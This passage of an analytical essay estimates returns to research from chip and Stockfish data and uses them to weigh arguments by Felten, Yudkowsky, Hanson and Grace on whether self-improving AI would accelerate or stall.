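Bloom and colleagues' figures agree with this. On their narrow measure, Intel's own research grew by 13.6% a year and transistor counts by 35%, so research doubled about every five years and transistor counts about every two. Bloom and colleagues therefore describe the same history as Yudkowsky, in which the technology doubled more than once for each doubling of research, but engineers needed ever more research to keep up the pace.

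The 347-fold rise in Intel's research exaggerates the growth in the research behind its chips, because in 1971 Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research. It could draw on discoveries made at Fairchild and elsewhere, which its own accounts did not include. The industry total better measures the research that the progress required.

Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have doubled its research staff, at considerable expense, but it did not try to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. Yudkowsky concluded that Intel expected its largest gains from discoveries that have to come one after another. That would imply a λ well below one, although he did not use the term. Shulman suggested another reason, that Intel may have been waiting for discoveries made outside the company.

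Yudkowsky also mentions that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to keep up with the industry's expectations for Moore's Law. That would complicate any estimate from these data, because the smooth curve would reflect a target, and spending would have risen when the target became harder to reach.

### Counting Stockfish's tests

Stockfish offers better data because both its progress and its research input have varied from month to month. Volunteers' computers test each proposed change on a shared system called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as the research input. As the output, they converted 255 measurements of Stockfish's rating gains into savings in computation. A gain of *D* rating points counts as an efficiency improvement by a factor of exp(*D*/143), so efficiency doubles with every 99 points or so.

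Efficiency jumped in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a neural network, so a smooth curve would not fit this record. Erdil and colleagues instead modeled progress as a random process in which research usually brings small gains and occasionally a very large one. They estimated λ and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the actual record most probable. To measure the uncertainty, they repeated the fit 100 times on resampled data. The intervals below are the estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

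| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | Meaning of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | 0.24 to 0.55 | Twice as many tests make progress 31% faster |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | 0.35 to 0.61 | At twice the efficiency, the same tests bring 28% slower progress |
| *r* | 0.825 | 0.15 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Twice the research brings 0.83 of a doubling |

The interval for *r* includes one, so the data don't establish that returns were below one. They do give some evidence that testing affected progress, with a *p*-value of 0.004 for the hypothesis that λ is zero. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the record and used it to predict the rest. The version with an effect of testing made the later data about 16 times as probable as the version without one. Erdil and colleagues still called the evidence weaker than they would like and thought other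 controls might overturn it.

The cruder method divides one growth rate by the other, as the calculation for chips does. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives an *r* of 2.4. This method assumes that efficiency and research have both settled into steady growth, which they had not for Stockfish. If *r* is 0.825, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. In that case, much of the 55% came from early gains that were easy to find and could not continue at the same pace.

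Later results are roughly in line with that. In Pohl's tests, Stockfish gained about 29 points a year between versions 16 and 19, which is 20% a year using the same conversion. The close match may be luck, because it depends on how fast testing has grown since 2023 and because Pohl's games differ from the developers'.

### Cause, effect and the missing instrument

Progress may affect the number of tests as well as depend on it, a problem economists call endogeneity. When someone finds a promising new technique, programmers have more changes to try and volunteers may lend more computers. Tests and progress then rise together even if the extra tests achieve little, and the estimate of λ is too high. If developers instead run more tests because gains have become hard to find, heavy testing coincides with slow progress and the estimate is too low.

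The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects progress only by changing the amount of research. Electricity prices could in principle serve as one, because they might lead volunteers to switch their computers on or off without affecting the quality of anyone's ideas. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument with enough data and a believable link to testing but found none. The interval of 0.53 to 1.12 therefore accounts for random error but not this bias.

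The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the conversion from rating points to computation. If the true number of efficiency doublings is a fifth lower throughout, *r* is also a fifth lower. The gain from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, which several testers have measured, illustrates the size of this effect. The first row below uses Erdil and colleagues' conversion, and the other rows scale their estimate in proportion.

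| How the gain is converted | Doublings of efficiency | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 631 points in self-play, 99 points per doubling | 6.4 | 0.83 |
| 631 points in self-play, 73 points per doubling | 8.6 | 1.12 |
| 379 points on CCRL's list, 99 points per doubling | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| 32-fold handicap in direct matches | 5.0 | 0.65 |

The 73 points come from the Stockfish project's match at eight times the thinking time. The last row is probably the most trustworthy because it measures the saving in computation directly, and it suggests that 0.83 is somewhat too high. But scaling the whole record by one factor is a simplification, because later versions of Stockfish gain fewer points from a doubling of computation than earlier ones. A point gained recently should therefore count for more efficiency than one gained in 2013. Correcting for that would make recent progress look faster and raise *r*. The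 chess data are therefore compatible with returns above or below one, even before any correction for endogeneity.

### Other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated *r* for four other kinds of software. For each they had only an average rate of progress, and they measured research by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. Because they had a single observation for each kind, they started from a wide range of possible values, 0.03 to 37.5, and calculated how far the observation narrowed it. In the table, the figure for chips comes from Bloom and colleagues' data and the rest are Erdil and colleagues' estimates.

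| Technology | Ratio of growth rates | Fitted estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5.2 | – | – |
| SAT solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Stockfish | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| US economy | 0.27 | 0.25 | – |

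Stockfish had higher returns than three of the other four technologies by the ratio of growth rates, which treats them all alike. The fitted column shows lower returns for chess than for the other software, but that comparison is misleading because only Stockfish had enough data for the fit to move far from that ratio. Detailed records of computer vision or linear programming might lower their estimates too.

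The high figure for SAT solvers is especially poorly supported, because Erdil and colleagues had no measured rate of progress for them. They assumed that solver software doubled in efficiency every two years, based on Moore's two-year rule and the finding of Fichte, Hecher and Szeider that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the study, says that none of the four results is significantly above one. The interval for SAT solvers is entirely above one, but the caution is reasonable given the assumed doubling time.

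Later work has reused the chess figure without re-estimating it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls Erdil and colleagues' study the most detailed to date on returns to software research and quotes its figure of 0.83 for chess. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, takes returns of about 1.25 from the same study as typical of software, including chess, and allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty. However, the estimate for chess, the case with the best data, was below one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead uses data on AI itself and estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

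### When the research is miscounted

Leaving out part of the research doesn't bias the estimate of *r* if that part grows as fast as the rest, because *r* depends only on growth rates. The estimate is too high if the missing part grows faster and too low if it grows more slowly.

Stockfish's programmers are mostly volunteers, so a study of salaries or research budgets, like the one for chips, would miss nearly all their work. Counting tests includes their work but treats every test as the same amount of effort. A programmer can change one number in the code and submit it within minutes, while a new neural network design may take months of work before its first test. If the mix of small and large projects shifts, the number of tests can change while the hours of work stay the same.

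Ideas also move between projects. Houdini owed much of its strength to open-source engines, so dividing its progress by one author's hours would make returns look enormous. Stockfish borrowed from shogi programming for its 2020 jump and from Leela to train its current network. Fishtest records the work of adapting these ideas but not of developing them. Erdil and colleagues' model treats the 2020 jump as a rare stroke of luck, although part of it came from research elsewhere.

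Counting everyone who works on game-playing programs would include this research, but also much that never helped Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is new, a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. In the chip data, broadening the count roughly doubles *r*, from 2.5 with Intel's research alone to 5.2 with the whole industry's.

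Bloom and colleagues argue that discoveries from outside the chip industry don't undermine their finding, because such help would raise measured research productivity, which they found had fallen. They are right about the direction, but if outside help grew faster than the industry's own research, it also made the returns look higher than they were.

Sharing code can raise λ. Ten programmers who keep their code secret may each spend a year inventing the same pruning rule, so the field gets one rule from ten years of work. If the first to find it publishes it, the other nine can work on something else. A λ estimated from Stockfish, where everyone works on shared code, may therefore be too high for the commercial engines of the 1990s.

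The most serious omission is probably the computation used for testing, because it can grow much faster than the number of programmers. A Fishtest result combines a person's idea with thousands of games played on other people's computers. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, so detecting a gain of two points takes four times as many games as detecting a gain of four. Faster processors also search more positions in a game of the same length. The computation behind each test therefore probably grew as Stockfish's gains got smaller and its volunteers bought newer computers. If so, the true research input rose by more than 23% a year.

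A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose an engine's efficiency grows by 20% a year, while the number of programmers grows by 5% and testing computation by 35%. Suppose also that the two inputs matter equally, so total research input grows by 20%, the average of their rates.

| Input counted | Growth of input | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers only | 5% | 4 |
| Both | 20% | 1 |
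| Computation only | 35% | 0.57 |

In this example, doubling the number of programmers without increasing the computation used for testing would bring only half a doubling of efficiency. A forecaster who counted only programmers would expect four doublings.

The error is worse if programmers and computers can't easily replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that, in this case, the available computation limits how much extra labour can increase effective research. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own estimates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem for estimates of *r* in AI, where computation grew quickly throughout the period studied.

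The figures for chips could also have this flaw. Bloom and colleagues include equipment in research spending, but they divide all of that spending by wages. Wages rose while computing became vastly cheaper, so a dollar spent on an engineer's computer in 2014 bought far more computation than in 1971 yet counts as less research. How much this matters depends on whether computing power limited the engineers' progress. In an earlier post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would shorten the doubling time of Moore's Law only from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen. If he was right, cheaper computing explains little of the high return in chips. It could explain much more of the return in chess, where most changes must win a long series of games before Stockfish's developers accept them.

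## Do these records suggest that self-improving machines would speed up or stall?

Neither record settles whether self-improving machines would speed up or stall. People usually cite chess to argue that they would stall and Moore's Law to argue that they would speed up. The outcome depends mainly on how much extra research a better machine can do and how much harder each further improvement is to find, and most of the arguments rest on an assumed value for at least one of these.

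### The case for a stall

In January 2018, Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argued in a series of posts for CITP, the university's technology policy centre, that self-improving machines would stall. He showed a graph in which chess programs' Elo ratings had risen in nearly a straight line since the 1980s. Over the same years, computing capacity had grown exponentially, and he thought the performance of the algorithms had too. Exponential growth in the inputs had brought only linear growth in Elo, which he called the natural measure of playing skill.

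Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Suppose that a machine's intelligence *I* improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Leaving out the constant,

d*I*/d*t* = log *I*.

After a long time *T*, the solution is roughly *T* log *T*. This expression grows at the rate log *T* + 1, and its logarithm is log *T* + log log *T*. For large *T*, both are close to log *T*, so the two sides of the equation nearly match. This is only slightly faster than linear growth. A machine with an *I* of a million would gain only twice as much per year as one with an *I* of a thousand, so its percentage growth would be 500 times slower.

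Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know it. He based this view on complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources, and he thought that people who expect an explosion should have to show otherwise.

Yudkowsky described a harsher version in 2013, which he called the "intelligence fizzle", although he doesn't believe it. An AI puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself and gets back only log(*w*). If it adds that return to the original work, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive returns are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. They level off almost immediately because each return is tiny compared with the work that produced it. In this scenario, if one copy of the mathematician John von Neumann did 1,000 units of work, a million copies would do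 a billion units but achieve only three times as much.

Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length. Thorstad (2024) has since made a related argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. *Summary against the singularity hypothesis* gives the hardware part of the argument. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The summary concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

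### What counts as linear?

Some of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he accepted that the mathematics allows either description. He defined a second rating, ExpElo, by exponentiating Elo. The two ratings give the same predictions, but a straight line in Elo becomes an exponential curve in ExpElo. If each doubling of computation adds 60 Elo points, a suitably scaled ExpElo rating grows roughly as the square root of computation.

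Felten still preferred Elo. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone used it in arguments about AI, and the US Chess Federation's skill classes each span 200 points. These are good reasons to rank chess players by Elo, but they don't show that a machine's ability to do research would behave like an Elo rating. Another reader, Sami Liedes, argued that we can only put players in order of strength, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess, but said that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. An error rate can't fall below zero, though, so progress on that scale must eventually level off, however much the systems improve.

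Grace made the general point in 2013 that progress slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other. She suggested measuring the output in the same units as the input to predict whether self-improvement would accelerate.

The input to research is the amount of work that researchers do. If a program can do the same research with half the computation, its owners can run two copies on the same machine, which doubles the research input regardless of the program's score on a scale of skill. Another of Felten's readers, Michael Morehouse, made a similar point about chess. He asked why making as many copies of a program as people like wouldn't count as an explosion, even if programs can hardly get any better. Felten correctly replied that nobody has much use for vast numbers of chess programs, but people would have a use for that many researchers.

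Copies might duplicate each other's work, and many average researchers might not equal one brilliant one. In the idea production function, the exponent λ accounts for duplication, while β describes how much harder improvement becomes as the technology advances. If β is 1, a fixed amount of research always adds the same absolute amount of efficiency. The β estimated from the chip data is 0.2, so a fixed amount of research adds a larger absolute amount as chips improve, although the percentage gain falls.

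The table shows how a program's efficiency *A* would grow under different combinations of these assumptions, with λ set to 1.

| Research done by the machines is proportional to | β | Equation, without constants | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| log *A* | 1 | d*A*/d*t* = log *A* | About *T* log *T* |
| log *A* | 0.2 | d*A*/d*t* = *A*^0.8 log *A* | About (*T* log *T*)^5 |
| *A* | 1 | d*A*/d*t* = *A* | Exponential |
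| *A* | 0.2 | d*A*/d*t* = *A*^1.8 | Infinite in a finite time |

Felten's equation, in the first row, depends on two pessimistic assumptions: that a better machine does only logarithmically more research, and that β is as high as 1. Changing only the first makes growth exponential. Changing only the second makes growth much faster than in Felten's equation, though still slower than any exponential in the long run.

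The history of chips is strong evidence against the second assumption, at least for hardware. If 18 times as many engineers had worked on chips from 1971 onward, each adding transistors at the 1971 rate, a processor in 2014 would have had fewer than a million transistors. Actual processors had billions. Yudkowsky similarly argues that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would also falsely imply that human engineers could not have improved computers exponentially.

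### Better programs are also an output

The fizzle argument and the hardware argument both rely on diminishing returns from giving a fixed method more computation. Most fixed-software curves in chess show such returns, with each doubling of computation adding fewer points than the last. But a self-improving program would change its method. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, and no fixed-software curve for Stockfish 3 could have predicted that improvement.

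Better software and extra hardware can also make each other more valuable. Yudkowsky compares this to a million-dollar innovation that makes a company 1% more efficient, which is a terrible investment for a company worth ten million dollars but a great one for a company worth a billion. In the same way, a better algorithm is worth more to an AI that runs on more computers.

Felten's graph avoids part of this objection because it shows the best program of each period, so it includes gains from software. But he counts better algorithms as an input to chess strength. For a machine that designs its successor, better algorithms are the output of the research, and Felten says they improved exponentially. His evidence therefore shows linear growth in playing strength and exponential growth in the efficiency of the programs. An explosion would depend more directly on efficiency, because efficiency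 determines how many copies can run on the available hardware.

### The limit of perfect play

Felten also expected chess progress to stop because no player can do better than perfect play, a reason that doesn't depend on the choice of scale. He imagined a player who, on 1% of her moves, makes a mistake that a perfect opponent can exploit. In games of 50 moves each, he reasoned, she plays perfectly half the time. If she breaks even with a perfect opponent in those games and loses all the others, she scores 25%, which puts her less than 200 Elo points below perfection. Because some games contain two or more mistakes, about 60% actually contain none, so the gap is at most about 145 points.

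Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect play at a rating of about 3,600. He rated Stockfish at about 3,400 at the time and thought AlphaZero might be near 3,500. At 50 points a year, programs would reach that limit within a few years.

This forecast has turned out partly right. On SSDF's list, which uses slow games, the top rating rose by only 28 points between July 2020 and December 2023. But the estimated limit was probably too low. If perfect play were only 200 points above the Stockfish of early 2018, no later engine could be more than 200 points above that version. The newest release at the time was Stockfish 8, and Stockfish 18 is rated about 350 points above it on the Computer Chess Index, even in the slower of the index's tests. Those games are still quick, so Stockfish 8 may have played further from perfection in them than in the games behind Felten's figure.

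A correspondence chess master who commented on Felten's post proposed a more direct test, in which engines would play positions covered by the endgame tables, without access to those tables, and testers would count their mistakes. This would measure how far the engines are from perfect play in simple endgames, but not in the much more complicated positions where most games are decided.

Even if we knew exactly how well chess can be played, we would learn little about how much machine design can improve. A chess program can't do better than win every game that can be won, but nobody knows whether today's computers and algorithms are near the best possible ones.

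### When researchers run on their own chips

The simplest argument for a speed-up starts from the popular version of Moore's Law, in which human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the researchers were programs running on those computers, they would work twice as fast after the first doubling, so the second would take 9 months and the third 4.5. The periods add up to 36 months, at which point computers would be infinitely fast.

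In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a blog post from 2008, Yudkowsky derived this result with calculus. Let *t* be calendar time, *y* the time that the researchers experience, and *s* the speed of their computers. The usual form of Moore's Law is *s* = *e*^*t*, in suitable units. Yudkowsky assumed that progress really depends on how long the researchers have worked, so that *s* = *e*^*y*. For human researchers, *y* and *t* pass at the same rate, so the past record fits both formulas equally well. For researchers who run on the computers, *y* passes at the rate *s*:

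d*y*/d*t* = *e*^*y*.

Dividing both sides by *e*^*y* and integrating from *y* = 0 at *t* = 0 gives 1 − *e*^(−*y*) = *t*. Therefore

*y* = −ln(1 − *t*), and *s* = 1/(1 − *t*).

Speed becomes infinite at *t* = 1, where one unit of time is the 18/ln 2 = 26 months that human researchers take to raise the speed by a factor of *e*. The simpler version gives 36 months because the researchers keep their old computers until each doubling is complete. In the equation they upgrade continuously, so the first doubling takes only 13 months.

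Felten, in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, wrote that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting growth to become infinite in a finite time. Yudkowsky's equation offers one, but only if its assumptions hold all the way, which he agrees they can't. No physical computer can do infinite computation in finite time, and he called the scenario not "the tiniest bit realistic". It assumes that:

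- the researchers, and everyone who buys the chips and pays for the factories, run on the chips themselves;
- robots and sensors speed up as much as the researchers do;
- better chips always make minds faster, even when the improvement consists of more processors working in parallel;
- the technology doesn't reach physical limits;
- the same amount of research time always produces another doubling.

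The history of chips casts doubt on at least two of these. Clock speeds have risen little since 2004, so minds running on chips would have become much faster since then only if each mind's work could be split across many processors. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research time alone did not drive the doublings.

Delays in chip progress would matter less in this scenario than they do now. Yudkowsky considered a case in which researchers already running 64 times faster than people make no progress on chips for ten years of their own time. Only about eight weeks would pass on the calendar, again assuming that experiments also run 64 times faster.

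In the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that feeding progress back into research doesn't always cause an explosion. One of his examples was a technology that follows *y* = log *t*, which becomes d*y*/d*t* = log *y* once the feedback begins. This is Felten's equation with different letters. Yudkowsky and Felten use the same mathematical step but start from different curves. For chip design, the exponential fits the past much better than the logarithm.

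### A threshold that can be measured

The idea production function replaces these rival curves with exponents that researchers can try to estimate. It gives the growth rate of efficiency *A* as θ × *I*^λ × *A*^(−β), where *I* is now the research input. Epoch AI considers the case in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing power *c*. Doubling their efficiency then doubles the research they can do, so *I* = *cA*. Substituting this into the formula gives

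growth rate of *A* = θ × *c*^λ × *A*^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up as efficiency rises if λ is greater than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and stays constant if the two are equal. Since the returns to research *r* equal λ/β, the dividing line is *r* = 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

| Case | λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
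|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research never gets harder | 1 | 0 | No limit | 0.50 |
| Chips | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.57 |
| Dividing line | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Stockfish | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| US economy | 1 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

The first row reproduces the sequence of 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The second row adds the 18-fold fall in chip researchers' productivity to the formula. With the same initial pace, growth then becomes infinite after about 32 months instead of 26. Falling research productivity is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion.

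The result for chips is more sensitive to λ, which Bloom and colleagues set to 1 without measuring it. If λ were 0.4, close to the estimate for Stockfish, β would have to be 0.08 to keep *r* at 5. Each doubling would then take 80% as long as the last, and growth would become infinite after almost seven years. So *r* determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly.

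Epoch AI treats the Stockfish estimate as weak evidence against an explosion. But an *r* slightly below one implies that growth would slow gradually rather than stop. With the central estimates for Stockfish, the growth rate would halve only after efficiency had risen almost 4,000-fold. If λ exceeded β by the same small margin, the growth rate would double after the same improvement, so near the threshold the two outcomes would look much the same for a long time.

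More computing power also weakens the case for a stall. If *r* stays at 0.825 but the stock of computing power grows by 10% a year, software growth tends towards *r*/(1 − *r*) times that rate, or about 47% a year, because each gain in efficiency also lets the new computers do more research. If AI systems improved chips as well as software, doubling total research would bring *r* doublings of efficiency from each technology, so growth could accelerate as long as the two values of *r* added up to more than one. The value for chips alone would exceed one, but new designs don't increase the stock of computing power until factories have made the chips.

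These calculations use Stockfish only as an analogy. A more efficient Stockfish can play stronger chess on the same computer, but it can't write its own code or invent a new type of neural network. The step *I* = *cA* describes a machine that can do research, which no chess engine has been able to do.

### What fixed computing power and slow experiments would do

The threshold also depends on the assumption that research consists only of thinking. Researchers also need experiments, and Epoch AI warns that better software might not greatly reduce the computation that experiments require. Suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally to research, and that the amount of experimentation is fixed. Doubling the machines' efficiency then raises the research input by a factor of √2 instead of 2. Growth accelerates only if λ/2 is greater than β, so the threshold for *r* rises from 1 to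 2. The estimate for chips would still be above the threshold, but the one for Stockfish would be further below it. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, extra thinking stops helping once the researchers have enough ideas to keep the computers busy.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses both this obstacle and the months it can take to train each new generation of AI. It argues that neither has to prevent acceleration, because better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. A central disagreement is whether these efficiency gains would continue. Chess gives some reason for pessimism, since tests take more computation as the gains get smaller. However, a more efficient engine can also play a game of the same quality in less time, which offsets some of the added computation.

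Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future would hardly speed up their work. Jed, a former Intel employee, disagreed in the discussion of *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He estimated that such computers would let engineers complete a chip design hundreds of times faster, because simulation and testing took so much computation. But the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and developing a new process takes a lot of physical experimentation, much of which faster computers would not speed up. He therefore assumed, conservatively, that they would not speed up process development at all.

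Suppose that an 18-month doubling consists of 9 months of thinking followed by 9 months of experiments and construction, and that only the thinking speeds up, taking half as long after each doubling. The first three doublings then take 18, 13.5 and 11.25 months. However fast the researchers think, a doubling still takes at least 9 months, so progress never becomes more than twice as fast as it was at the start.

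Jed's account led Yudkowsky to ask whether Moore's Law would slow within five or ten years, because Intel was no longer getting the faster serial processors that its simulations needed. Growth in transistors per piece of silicon later slowed, but manufacturing also became harder for other reasons, so the slowdown is weak evidence that slower simulations caused it.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report suggests a way to tell whether thinking or equipment limits a field. If a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, their time is probably scarcer than its equipment. In particle physics and astronomy, where equipment is scarcer, researchers schedule every minute on their instruments. Yudkowsky infers that thinking limits most research, since most laboratories close at night. He adds that if equipment became the main limit, investors would have more reason to build faster equipment, but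 he accepts that the time needed to build it could slow an intelligence explosion.

Tom Reed, a podcast host, thinks that the scarce resource would be feedback from the real world. An isolated AI could keep improving its test scores without becoming more capable in general. Chess programs mostly avoid this problem because the result of a game is what their developers want to improve. Stockfish's steady progress may therefore be a poor guide to fields where good feedback is slow or expensive.

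### Trends or causes?

Some of the disagreement is about how to use historical trends. Yudkowsky recalls asking Kurzweil about a graph that extended Moore's Law past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. He wondered why minds that powerful would still take as long as people to produce the next generation of chips. Kurzweil answered that Moore's Law would continue because of machine superintelligence. He also seemed to suggest that chip design might become harder at the same rate as the machines became better at it. Yudkowsky notes that this was an impromptu reply in 2001 and that Kurzweil may have changed his mind since.

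Kurzweil treated the trend as fundamental and expected the technology to develop however the trend required. In the idea production function, his answer amounts to λ = β, or an *r* of exactly one. In the chip record, however, the measured *r* was about 5. Yudkowsky tested the idea by imagining minds running a million times faster than ours, which would experience a year in 31 seconds. If they still needed 18 calendar months to double the speed of their computers, each doubling would take them 1.5 million years of thought.

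He compared the mistake to one the economist Robert Lucas identified in 1976. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between unemployment and inflation, called the Phillips curve, while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped restraining inflation so that unemployment would fall, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that predicting a new policy's effect requires modeling the causes behind a trend. By the same reasoning, a version of Moore's Law that holds when humans do the research need not hold when machines do it.

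Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, distrusted such causal models. He preferred what psychologists call the outside view, predicting a case from the record of similar cases instead of its details. For example, people better estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year. For the future of AI, Hanson's similar cases were the arrivals of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which led to much faster growth. He extrapolated from them to a new era in which the economy doubles every week to every month. He and Yudkowsky agreed that growth could speed up, but Hanson expected the acceleration to come from the whole economy, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might produce it.

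Hanson also warned that it is "way too easy" to invent new abstractions, and that people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. In *Vet Abstractions*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he calls this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their exchanges from 2008 onwards, includes one such case. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few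 important ones.

Stockfish's history mostly supports Hanson on that point. Its progress came from many small changes by many contributors, and its biggest single improvement depended on an idea from shogi programming. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never formed a strong feedback loop, because they didn't speed up his team's work enough to sustain further improvement. This distinction is fair but easier to apply after a project has failed than before it starts.

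Yudkowsky objected to the outside view mainly because everyone chooses different cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky saw no way to settle such a dispute, whereas people can at least compare causal models with the evidence. He seems right that a trend over time can't show what happens when its causes change. But Hanson was right to demand measurements. In 2008 Yudkowsky's model had no measured value for how quickly research gets harder, and Hanson told him that it left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. The idea production function includes some of those parts, and its exponents now have estimates, though with large uncertainties.

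Yudkowsky no longer thinks Moore's Law would play much part in an intelligence explosion. He began asking at seventeen what would happen once computers did the research. By 2008 he was calling Moore's Law "a red herring", and in 2013 he wrote that he expected better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. An AI would also have little reason to wait years for a new chip factory if it could improve its code or rent existing computers. He compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the AI can keep reinvesting, the second grows about 6,400-fold in a year.

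That kind of explosion would depend on the returns to software research, so the high *r* for chips does little to support it. The closest measurement in these records, the *r* of 0.83 for Stockfish, is too uncertain to rule out either a speed-up or a slowdown.

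## How far can chess and chips stand in for present-day AI?

Chess has a long record of progress partly because its programs kept improving and were easy to score. If they had stopped improving in 1970, few volunteers would have spent decades running test games. Transistor counts also became famous because they kept doubling. Both technologies drew attention because they did well, so estimates based on them may be too optimistic about other fields, especially about how steady progress is.

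Grace discussed this bias in 2013. She gave more weight to competitions than to surveys of past successes, and more weight to problems that people had singled out before knowing how much progress there would be. She also warned that easily measured qualities may improve faster than the ones people care about, because developers aim at what is measured.

### Grace's other fields

Grace's report covers six areas, counting chess and Go as one. In the table, a stone is one step of the handicap that a weaker Go player receives, and mixed integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers.

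| Field | Measured progress | What hardware and software contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Go | About one stone a year for three decades | Roughly half each |
| Satisfiability (SAT) competitions | Solving times down 12% to 29% a year, 2007–2011 | Mostly software, since the machines changed little |
| Factoring | From about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 | Unclear; processor time rose about 10,000-fold from 1990 |
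| Simulations of nuclear fusion | Exponential growth in effective speed | Roughly half each |
| Simulations of simplified magnets, 1970–1995 | Ten orders of magnitude | Three from hardware, seven from algorithms |
| Mixed integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | Software, tested on fixed hardware |
| Linear programming, before 2004 | About 5 million-fold | 1,600-fold from hardware, 3,300-fold from software |
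| Parsing sentences | 90% accuracy in 1992, 93.2% in 2008 | Not separated |

Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, or a third to a half of the total. The rows that give both contributions are at or above the top of that range, perhaps because of how the examples were picked. The fusion and magnet figures come from a report that argued for funding such simulations, and Grace suspected that its authors had chosen examples that showed progress.

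The SAT data show how large this bias can be. João Marques-Silva, who works on these solvers, listed problems to illustrate how fast they had improved. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 180,000-fold gain, although it is unclear how much of that came from faster computers. In the competitions, the average time for industrial and handcrafted problems fell by 35% over two years. At that pace, solvers would become about 4.5 times faster in seven years. Even Marques-Silva's list includes a problem that no solver finished within the time limit in any year.

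Grace's summary puts the competition gains at only 5% to 15% a year, lower than most of the figures in her tables. Those tables also show that performance improved more on harder problems. Solving times fell by 24% a year for industrial and handcrafted problems that had taken over 100 seconds, but by only 9% for those that had taken less than one second. The measured rate of software progress therefore depends on which problems the tester includes, much as it depends on the level of play in chess.

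These fields confirm that large gains from software are not unique to chess. They are much weaker evidence for any particular split between hardware and software, and they don't show that progress is generally smooth. Linear programming gained little from better algorithms between 2004 and 2011, after its earlier 3,300-fold improvement. In the Ing Challenge, where Go programs played strong young humans, the handicap that programs needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year but did not change over another three years.

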